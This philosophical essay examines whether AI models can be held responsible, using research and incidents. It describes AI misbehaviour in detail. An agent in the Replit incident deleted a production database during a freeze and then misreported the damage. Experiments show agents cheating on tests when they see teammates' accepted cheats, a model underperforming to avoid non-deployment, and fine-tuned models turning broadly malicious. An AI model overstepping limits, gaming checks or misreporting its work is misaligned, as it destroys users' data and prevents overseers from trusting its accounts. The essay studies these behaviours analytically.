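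Courtenage thinks adding randomness to a machine wouldn't make it responsible. A person who rolls a die to decide whom to harm has chosen to obey the die, but a machine's randomness is part of its design. Letting the machine rewrite itself wouldn't help either, because it would judge the changes by standards that came from the original design. Companies are also designed, but he thinks they can be responsible because their human members bring in their own values.

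One reply is that upbringing shapes people too. Nobody picks their parents or their first moral lessons, and List points out that a judge doesn't ask whether defendants controlled the whole process that formed their character. If judges did, nobody would be legally responsible for anything. Courtenage cites Michael Garnett's argument that people can be free enough to be responsible despite the influence of educators and others, so long as that influence stays below some threshold. Courtenage allows that a machine with a sufficiently "weak" design might also qualify, such as a robot told only to make humans happy by being happy itself and left to learn how, but he doesn't say where the threshold lies.

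Training a model resembles upbringing because a model has no earlier character for its first training to displace. Y, by contrast, had values before X interfered, and part of the reason for excusing him is that the planted desires displaced his own. Training also resembles manipulation, because a developer can test a model thousands of times and retrain it until the results are acceptable, which is far more control than any parent has.

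As Watson argued, however, the origin of a trait may not matter much for attributability. If a manipulator made someone cruel years ago, and the cruelty has shown in everything he has done since, it is hard to deny that he is cruel now, though it may well be unfair to punish him for it. Courtenage's objection is therefore stronger against blaming a model than against describing its character. It still has some force when an act fits nothing else about the person, as with a man hypnotised this morning.

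### Narrow training with broad effects

Courtenage's comparison also assumes that designers know what they are planting. Experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, show that they may not. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a set of harmless questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers (roughly, malicious or deceptive ones) 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

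The control experiments help explain this. The effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent implied by the training examples. A malicious assistant would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them, and training on examples of this seems to strengthen that whole character.

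Later work that looks inside models supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that is present before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bad training amplified features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models with public weights. Turning up individual features in well-behaved models induced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal.

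These are close to List's two tests. The conduct mostly disappears without the internal state and appears in unrelated conversations when the state is present. The match isn't perfect, since even a strongly altered model often answered harmlessly. Keshet could also accept these findings and still say that none of this means anything to the model. But the findings are good evidence that a single inner tendency can drive many different acts, which is much of what people mean by a character trait.

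It also weakens the comparison with manipulation, because X knew what he was planting in Y, while someone can assemble flawed code without thinking about Nazis. The trait is still not the model's own achievement. If 6,000 examples can change so much, a model's character is less settled than an adult's. An investigator has to test the exact version that acted, including any fine-tuning by a customer, because the developer's original release may behave quite differently.

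### Testing for a disposition

We had only one lapse in fifteen years by which to judge the friend who skipped a meeting to see a film, and we can't rerun that day to see how often she would do it again. An investigator can do something close to this with a model. They can restart it from just before the harmful act, as Anthropic did when it resampled its own 2026 incidents, and count how often the act recurs. They can then reword the situation without changing the facts, and next put the same temptation into very different tasks. Finally, they can compare the act with the rest of the model's conduct.

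Suppose a coding agent runs out of disk space halfway through a job and deletes a customer's backups, though its instructions forbid it to delete anything it didn't create. An investigator restarts it 20 times from the moment the disk filled up, and it deletes the backups in 16 of those runs.

The observed rate is 80%, but 20 runs is a small sample. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

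(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 16 deletions in 20 runs, this gives a range of about 58% to 92%. Even at the low end, the agent deletes the backups more often than not. So the original deletion was not a fluke, and the investigator can reasonably attribute to this version a disposition to delete them in this situation. They can't yet call it reckless with other people's data. The range accounts only for random variation between runs, and all 20 runs started from the same text, so one unusual phrase in it could have caused all 16 deletions. If the rate stays high after the text is reworded, and the agent also overwrites other people's files and cancels their jobs when these get in its way, "reckless" starts to look like a fair description.

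Suppose the agent had deleted the backups in only 2 of the 20 runs. The interval for its deletion rate would be about 3% to 30%. The agent could clearly do it again, but it usually leaves the backups alone, so the deletion looks more like the friend's trip to the cinema. This result also doesn't show that the agent is worse than one that deleted nothing in 20 runs, because the interval for 0 in 20 goes up to about 16%. With 20 deletions in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 15%. A company whose disks fill up a thousand times a year should not accept that rate, even though the agent doesn't typically delete backups.

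Both results could also come from one agent. It might delete the backups in 16 runs when the instructions say that the job must finish tonight, but in only 2 when the investigator removes that sentence. The two intervals don't overlap, so the deadline almost certainly matters, and the investigator should attribute to the agent a willingness to break rules under time pressure.

A few runs without harmful answers prove little about a model's character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad material and asked each version 350 questions. All six versions gave harmful answers to a larger share of the questions when the researchers took the worst of ten runs than when they ran each question once. Betley and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when a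 question's format was closer to that of the training data, so an investigator who turns a coding incident into a polite question about ethics may miss the problem.

Asking a model what it is like is also a risky way to judge whether an act fits its other conduct. Three of Weckauff and colleagues' six versions picked the description of a well-behaved AI as their own in every trial. Over ten runs, those three gave harmful answers to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

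### Cheating in company

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents that changing the setting can change the result dramatically. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and told an agent that couldn't finish honestly to stop and explain why. Getting past the faulty test anyway counted as cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

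In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Some agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, and the table shows the results for different versions of that record.

| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |
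| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% (59 of 172) |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

An investigator who tested this model only on its own would have called it fairly honest. The weights were the same in every row.

Vaid offers two explanations. Seeing an accepted cheat may lead the agent to think that whoever runs the system tolerates cheating, or it may teach the agent how to cheat by giving it an example of code that passes. These explanations lead to different judgments of the model's character. If the first is right, the model gives a written rule less weight than signs that nobody enforces it. If the second is right, the agents working alone may have been just as willing to cheat but failed to see how.

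Evidence that a cheat was accepted and knowledge of how to cheat both seem to increase cheating. The sentence about acceptance contained no method and raised cheating to 44%. An anonymous snippet of working cheat code, with no sign that anyone had accepted it, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Vaid found that agents often cited the acceptance in their stated reasoning, but gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, because stated reasoning can leave out the real causes.

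How long the change in behavior lasts helps determine whether to attribute it to the instance or to the model version. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above 32%. So the increased tendency to cheat belonged mostly to the instance that had seen the cheat, though how easily instances pick up that tendency is a property of the model version.

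### Does sensitivity to surroundings defeat attribution?

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Experiments in the 1970s and 1990s suggested that people help strangers more when they smell something pleasant, such as cinnamon rolls, and less when a lawnmower is running nearby. Philosophers called situationists concluded that character traits explain much less of what people do than we suppose. If the situationists are right about people, their conclusion might seem even more plausible for a model that goes from 7% to 94% because of a line in a file.

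Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran a version of the smell experiments on language models. They placed morally irrelevant short stories or pictures before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the moral action. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, whose probability of choosing the moral action fell by more than 30% on average in cases with a clear right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

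Much of that drop seems to come from adding text of any kind. Every kind of story made this model worse, including the pleasant ones, and across all the models an unpleasant story lowered the probability by at most a little over 10% more than a neutral one did. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4.1, the one large model in the study, showed no reliable effect in several of the tests. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

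Shaw and colleagues see their results as support for a situationist view of models and as a reason to shift responsibility to the people who build and deploy them. They also mention two replies philosophers have made in defense of human character. One is that the experiments show only that virtue is rare, since it is a skill that few people fully acquire. The other is that having a trait never meant behaving the same way in all circumstances. A man who is honest except when his friends are cheating still has a character that can be described accurately.

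The second reply fits Vaid's agents well. Their conduct changed with their surroundings, but in a regular way, in response to information about whether anyone would enforce the rule. They can therefore be described as having a disposition to cheat once others have got away with it.

Surroundings alone can't explain the results either, because other models behaved differently in the same surroundings. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. These results don't show that Claude models are honest in general. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

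Shaw and colleagues' distractors are a better reason to withhold attribution, because a foul smell neither is nor appears to be a reason to abandon an injured stranger. If it turned out that the coding agent deleted the backups only when someone had earlier complained about the smell in the office, it would be odd to call the agent ruthless or careless. "Erratic" would be fairer, and the investigator would learn more from asking who let the complaint into the agent's instructions.

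## Asking a model for its reasons and weighing its answer

An investigator who has rerun the coding agent may know how often it deletes the backups and whether a deadline makes this more likely. They can also ask the agent why it deleted them. It will almost certainly answer, and the answer will probably sound reasonable whether or not it is true.

### Justifying an act and answering for it

Justifying an act means giving reasons in its favour, which anyone can do, as a defence lawyer does for a client. Answering for an act means giving the reasons you acted on, so that others can criticise them. Suppose a manager turns down an applicant because of her accent and, when a colleague asks why, points to a two-year gap in her CV. The gap may be a good reason to turn her down, but he hasn't answered for what he did. If the colleague convinces him that the gap doesn't matter, he will probably find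 some other fault.

Language models are very good at justifying things, because they learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves. A reply should meet three further conditions before it counts as answering for an act:

- It reports what produced the act.
- It doesn't take its shape from what would please the questioner.
- If the model accepts a criticism of its reasons, its later conduct changes.

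Requiring a true report is consistent with Smith and Hubbs, who both allow that a person can be answerable without being able to give her reasons. They are discussing whom it makes sense to ask, which is a separate question from how far to trust the reply. "I don't remember" and "no reason" can both be true reports. An invented reason is worse than either, because the critic then pursues something that played no part in the act.

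If a model admits to whatever its questioner suggests, its confession adds no evidence, even when it is true, because the model is right only when the questioner is. To update on a confession, a reviewer multiplies the odds that the model did it by the rate at which the model confesses to things it did, divided by the rate at which it confesses to things it didn't do. Suppose the reviewer starts at 50% and the model confesses to 95% of the things it did. If it also confesses to 80% of the things it didn't do, a confession raises the probability to only 54%. If it confesses to just 5% of them, a confession raises it to 95%.

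The condition about later conduct comes from why we ask people for their reasons, which is partly to change their minds. A flatmate who agrees every time that he shouldn't read your post, and then reads it, isn't really taking part in the exchange. But people can sincerely accept criticism and still relapse, so the condition requires only that accepting the criticism makes the act less likely the next time a similar temptation comes up.

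### Hints that models follow and don't mention

To test whether a model's explanation includes what produced its answer, researchers can ask it a question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it.

In the early experiments that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, models generally gave reasons for a biased answer that left out the bias. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work in which other researchers cut Claude models' stated reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

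Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, tend to do better, but they still leave a lot out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to disclose what drove their answers, with disclosure as low as 25% for some types of hint. It also reports that, across twelve reasoning models with public weights and six types of hint, 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

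The 87.5% is probably too high, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without saying that it followed it. Chains of thought also tend to be longer than answers, so a keyword is more likely to turn up in them. But the 59-point gap suggests that a reviewer who reads only the final explanation will often miss a cause that the model had written down just before. *Lie to Me* adds that reasoning can look faithful and still omit a key factor, which can happen even when every sentence is true.

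A model's account of a method it never wrote down is harder to check. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can misdescribe the internal mechanisms they use to do calculations. This is unsurprising, because a model trained on many explanations of how to carry the one can repeat them whether or not it adds that way itself.

Training can bring a model's account of its decisions closer to how it makes them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weight the features in a decision by randomly generated amounts. When asked how much each feature counted, the models reported the weights accurately, and they couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have stored this knowledge during training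 rather than observed themselves deciding. If so, a reviewer could learn from their answers how that version of the model tends to decide, but not what happened in a particular run.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would have behaved if the input had been different. As the models' behaviour drifted away from the training examples, their predictions followed the new behaviour rather than the examples. This is encouraging because an investigator can check such a prediction by changing the input and running the model.

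### Can a model observe its own states?

To test whether a model can notice what is going on inside it, a researcher needs to know the right answer independently. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity on a prompt about a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity, so he knew the right answer, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

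With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. The released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey warns that the rest of a model's description of the experience, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to answer for an act. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model disowned it as an accident. But when he also added the "bread" pattern to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have consulted its own earlier states, not just the text, to judge whether it had meant the word, as a truthful answer would require. The experiment also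 shows how this check can go wrong, since the model took responsibility for a word that Lindsey had written.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on where they injected the pattern, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of trials and named the right one in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. Some of the reports may come from a tendency to say yes. In one setting, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it said yes more often when asked about an injected thought.

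Singh and colleagues doubt that models are detecting tampering at all. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and used only the wording of the prompt to push it towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported tampering in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

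*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports a less sceptical view. It traced the detection of injected patterns in Google's Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage circuit. Early features respond to the injected pattern and switch off later ones that would otherwise produce the answer "no", so detection is not just a general bias towards "yes". Training also weakened the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts had suppressed true reports along with false ones.

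The evidence is still mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that frontier models have some privileged access to their own policies, meaning access to information about how they would behave that an outside observer couldn't infer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that such access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so 20% may understate what current models can do. But noticing the word "bread" is very different from reporting why an agent decided to delete something hundreds of steps into a job.

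### Answers that suit the questioner

A blogger at AI Weirdness told ChatGPT that it had urged her startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and that the hire had gone badly. ChatGPT apologised, although no such conversation had taken place. A current model might well avoid this mistake, but the example shows that a model can apologise for something it didn't do, so an apology alone is no evidence that the act took place.

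A model's apparent audience can also affect its answers. Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about an incident in which the model had attacked real systems. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies, so the apparent audience must have influenced at least one of its two answers. Anthropic has since said that it relied too much on its models' statements about what they believed.

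### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the incentive to hide misconduct. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

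OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" to make the letter look right, then admitted in its confession that it had not kept to the counts.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 7% if the model broke them in 60% of cases, and 22% if it broke them in 20%.

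A model could presumably learn to fool the judge of its confessions too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Training will push it towards faking. But once it has faked a solution, it can easily prove that it did by pointing to the trick. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than a lie that fools the judge half the time.

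OpenAI tested confessions with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge about its answers, while its confessions became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%. This is good news for honesty, but the model was misbehaving more often even as it admitted it more reliably. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

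The argument for honesty depends on the truth being easy to verify, which is more plausible for what a model did than for why it did it. In one test, the model had a motive to perform badly because it had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse after training. In most of the failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the threshold, which is what someone asking for its reasons would most need to know.

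Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly to the things people ask about but not to things nobody thought to ask about. Most of the other missed confessions happened because the model had misunderstood an instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake, and rewarding honesty can't get a model to report an error it doesn't know about.

### What Replit's agent said about the deleted database

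In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. After nine days he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told it eleven times, in capitals, not to do this sort of thing. The Stack reports that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was one of the two best models in Lindsey's experiments.

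Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the question Lemkin put to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent replied that it had and explained itself at length. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion in a public post a few days later, which Fortune (2025) quotes. The table compares the agent's main statements with what is now known.

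| What the agent stated | What is now known |
|---|---|
| It deleted the live database without permission | True; Masad confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable |
| It wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | SaaStr gives the same figures, but may have got them from the agent |
| It broke a "protection freeze" designed to prevent such damage | Lemkin had ordered a freeze, but Replit had no way to enforce one |
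| It destroyed months of work | The project was nine days old, and Lemkin got the data back |
| Nobody could restore the database, because it had destroyed every version | False; Lemkin tried a rollback, and it worked |
| It saw empty query results and "panicked instead of thinking" | Logs could confirm the empty results; nothing is known to confirm the panic |
| The damage rated 95 out of 100 | Lemkin had asked for a score, and the number measures nothing |

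The confession to the deletion was true, but Lemkin's question had already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so a model that simply agreed with him would have said much the same. The number of records and the empty query results were new claims that someone could check.

Lemkin thought the agent's false statement about the rollback was a lie. Masad instead said, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documents. Replit's public quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, said that a rollback also reversed database changes. The agent probably didn't know this and made a confident statement anyway. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it. That might have helped, but a model that gives way under pressure can drop a true answer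 as well as a false one. Trying the rollback was a much better test than asking the agent another question.

"Panicked" is hard to assess because people often use such words to explain a destructive mistake, and that may be the only reason the model produced it. Gizmodo reported that Masad had promised a postmortem to determine exactly what happened. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, which SaaStr considers the biggest problem, but the replies quoted in the press don't mention it. An answer full of self-blame can draw attention away from causes like this. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS. The company's founder emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. One call to the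 hosting company's software could delete both the database and its backups without asking for confirmation.

Apologising also did not make Replit's agent behave better. It had written an apology email at Lemkin's request the day before he found the database gone. On 20 July, after the agent had admitted to a catastrophic failure, Lemkin reported that it had broken the freeze again in their first exchange of the day. Replit's engineers did more to prevent a repeat by separating the two databases and giving the agent the documentation.

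Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, thinks that pressing a model to admit its mistakes makes further mistakes more likely, because the model is then continuing a conversation full of confessed mistakes. He recommends correcting the mistake briefly or returning to the point in the conversation just before it. He gives no measurements, but Vaid's agents did carry cheating over from one problem to the next when the first was still in their context.

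### How people compare

People aren't reliable witnesses to their own reasons either. In 1970s experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes. Psychologists call this confabulation, giving a false account without intending to deceive. People can also misjudge their own memory. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people judge how well they have memorised something partly by how familiar it feels, rather than by inspecting the memory.

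Lederman and Mahowald see the same pattern in people and models. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people can detect that something unusual has happened in their thinking, but then make up what it was. Models therefore seem to differ from people only in degree when they report what produced an act. If being answerable required reporting one's reasons accurately, few people would qualify. Keshet would object that a person who confabulates has reasons and misreports them, while a model has no reasons at all. That is an objection to calling a model answerable, but it doesn't show that a model's reports predict its behaviour any worse than a person's reports predict theirs.

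People also tell questioners what they want to hear, and some have confessed to crimes they didn't commit. Getting a false confession from a person usually takes more than one message, whereas ChatGPT gave one after the single message about the giraffe. This difference is large but still one of degree, and the confession experiments suggest that training can reduce it.

People and models seem to differ more in kind when it comes to changing their later conduct. A person who accepts a criticism remembers it, and the same person faces the next temptation. An apology from a model instance without stored memory, however sincere, doesn't affect the next instance. An agent with stored memory could write the criticism down, but a note may not be enough. Vaid's fresh agents picked up little of the tendency to cheat from their predecessors' notes, and they might pick up just as little of a lesson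 about honesty.

We can test a model's explanation in a way we can't test a person's, by running the model again with one detail changed. A hiring manager can't go back and make the same decision for the first time again, with the same CV but an applicant who has a different accent.

### What a reviewer can infer

A model's explanation is most useful as a list of things to check. Suppose the coding agent says that it deleted the backups because it took them for temporary files. The investigator can rerun the agent from just before the deletion with the files labelled as customer backups. If it still deletes them in 16 of 20 runs, the explanation fails, because the agent would have deleted them anyway. If it stops deleting them, the result supports the explanation. It also helps to ask the agent for a prediction first, such as whether it would have spared the backups without a deadline, because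 a prediction is easier to score than an explanation.

The wording of the reviewer's question affects the answer. "What happened to the backups?" is less leading than "Why did you delete the backups without permission?" The reviewer can ask the agent the same neutral question in several copies of the transcript, since a reason that appears in only one of them was probably made up on the spot. The reviewer can also accuse the agent of something the logs show it didn't do. If it apologises for that too, its other confessions are weak evidence.

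Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is usually better evidence than an explanation it gave afterwards, because nobody had accused it of anything yet. That reasoning can still mislead, since a cue may have affected the model even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it. Leaving a cue out is therefore only weak evidence that it had no effect, though a cue that is mentioned was probably available to the model when it acted. A denial is worth checking against the logs before relying on it, particularly if training rewarded the model for denying things about itself.

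If an agent apologises and names the rule it broke, and the question hadn't mentioned that rule, the agent can probably recognise the violation when asked about it. Restating the rule is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent another violation. An apology isn't evidence of remorse, and the people who built and deployed the agent still have their own duty to explain. To test whether the apology affects later conduct, the reviewer can present the same temptation to delete backups again, once in the conversation where the agent apologised and once to a fresh instance. If deletions fell only in the first, that would mean the apology had changed the agent's behaviour only in that conversation, and other customers' backups would be no safer.

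## Whether a model can be blamed or punished

Suppose an investigator has shown that the coding agent deleted the customer's backups and that this version of the agent tends to do so under a deadline. The customer is furious and wants to know what will happen to the agent. To be accountable in Shoemaker's sense, the agent must be capable of regard for other people, because someone who resents an offender is asking the offender to take up the victim's point of view. There must also be a target that it makes sense to blame or sanction.

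An investigator can test a model's regard for others, even though nobody knows how to test it for feelings. The test is to change what the customer stands to lose and see whether the model acts differently. If it deletes a clinic's only patient records as readily as last year's test files, it is not treating the customer's interests as reasons. If it spares the clinic's records, those interests at least function as reasons, though Keshet would deny that they mean anything to the model.

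A model could pass this test and still be impossible to sanction. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes accountability as a sequence of steps, from a request for information to a judgment and a sanction, and holds that there is no accountability without the sanction.

### Sparrow's argument from suffering

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error, and the aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. He argues that it would eventually become unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, so the machine is the remaining candidate for blame.

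His argument against blaming the machine begins with the claim that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a fitting target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. We must therefore at least be able to imagine punishing them, and punishment has to make its target suffer. We can imagine docking a robot's wages, giving it electric shocks or destroying it, and this might satisfy our wish for revenge, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering as a result.

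For Sparrow, a robot's suffering must be serious enough that, if we found out we had punished the wrong robot, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Friction in unoiled gears or a missed game of online chess would not qualify. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls Sparrow's line of thought the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

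On Sparrow's argument, a wrongdoer can be responsible without still being around to punish. Sparrow allows that circumstances can stop us from punishing someone who is guilty, and a murderer who dies before the trial is still guilty. A model instance that ended with its task could be in the same position. For Sparrow, the instance can't be responsible because it couldn't have suffered even while it was running.

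One can doubt that blame must make punishment appropriate. You can resent the friend who went to the cinema, and she can be accountable for leaving you waiting, without anyone thinking that she ought to suffer. Sparrow could reply that being resented is unpleasant and therefore a mild punishment, but then we still have to ask whether anything is unpleasant for a model. One can also doubt that punishment requires suffering. A billionaire may feel nothing when he pays a speeding fine, but the fine is still a punishment because it takes something that belongs to him. If a setback to someone's interests is enough for punishment, the question is whether a model has any interests.

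### Tigard's reply

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, starts by asking what we are doing when we hold someone responsible. On one view, responsibility is a property that an agent has or lacks regardless of what anyone thinks, and our judgments are correct when they match that fact. On another, it is a process in which people respond to one another with resentment, gratitude, demands and penalties, and being responsible means being a suitable participant in these exchanges. Tigard adopts neither view in its extreme form, but he gives priority to the practices of holding one another responsible.

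Tigard then considers what blame and punishment achieve. We fine corporations even though they are unlikely to respond with remorse, and we can justify the fines by their results. He thinks that some of those we punish bear the consequences without being able to suffer as a human would. If that is enough, people can sanction a machine too. Restricting what a system may do, or rewriting it, would count as holding it to account if this corrected its behaviour.

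Tigard concedes that this isn't the robust kind of responsibility we ascribe to one another, which he calls natural. He also acknowledges that accounts that justify punishment by its results don't fully explain our attitudes and may not properly distinguish wrongdoers from other people. And he expects sanctions to work less well on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, objects that holding someone responsible can't make them responsible. Suppose Chinese officials arrest you on holiday and accuse you of spying, and a billion people who see the story on state television blame you for hiding a secret briefcase. Their blame doesn't give you any knowledge of where it is. Champagne adds that the meaning of "suffer" shifts in Tigard's argument. A robot suffers the consequences of a shutdown only in the sense that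 a bridge suffers damage in a storm, because the robot has nothing vital to gain or lose.

In a short response, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) repeats that AI systems are not candidates for the same sorts of responsibility as human beings, and adds that few theorists hold either view in its pure form.

The spy example is a good objection to a crude process view, which holds that anyone the crowd blames is to blame. It is a weaker objection to Strawson's version, because the practice he describes includes excuses, and "I didn't do it" is the most basic reply to an accusation. A crowd that kept blaming you after learning the truth would be breaking its own rules. But the practice also includes exemptions, and if the reasons for exempting small children also apply to models, the process view leads to the same conclusion as Champagne's.

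### Five purposes of punishment

Tigard's reply rests on results, so its strength depends on what the available measures achieve. A developer can retrain a model, restrict what agents built on it may do, or withdraw the version. Punishment is commonly justified as a way to give wrongdoers what they deserve, deter them and others, communicate condemnation, prevent further harm, or reform the offender.

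None of the three measures gives a model what it deserves unless the model can lose something that matters to it. Retributivists also want punishment to be proportionate to the offence. If one instance deletes some backups and the developer responds by withdrawing a version that held millions of conversations a day, nobody can say whether that is too harsh or too lenient, because nobody knows how to measure the loss to the model.

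Deterrence has to influence a choice before it is made. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares a scientist and an AI agent that could each make a failing simulation finish by loosening a check on its physics. The scientist knows that this could damage her career, which affects her choice. The agent has no career, and although engineers may update it or shut it down afterwards, DeBardeleben calls this engineering feedback, because it gave the agent no stake in the outcome when it chose.

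Arbel and colleagues expect incentives to work on anything that pursues goals, and they think a penalty can work without frightening the agent. But the agent must at least know about the penalty, expect to receive it, and have a goal that the penalty would set back. The experimental results so far are not encouraging.

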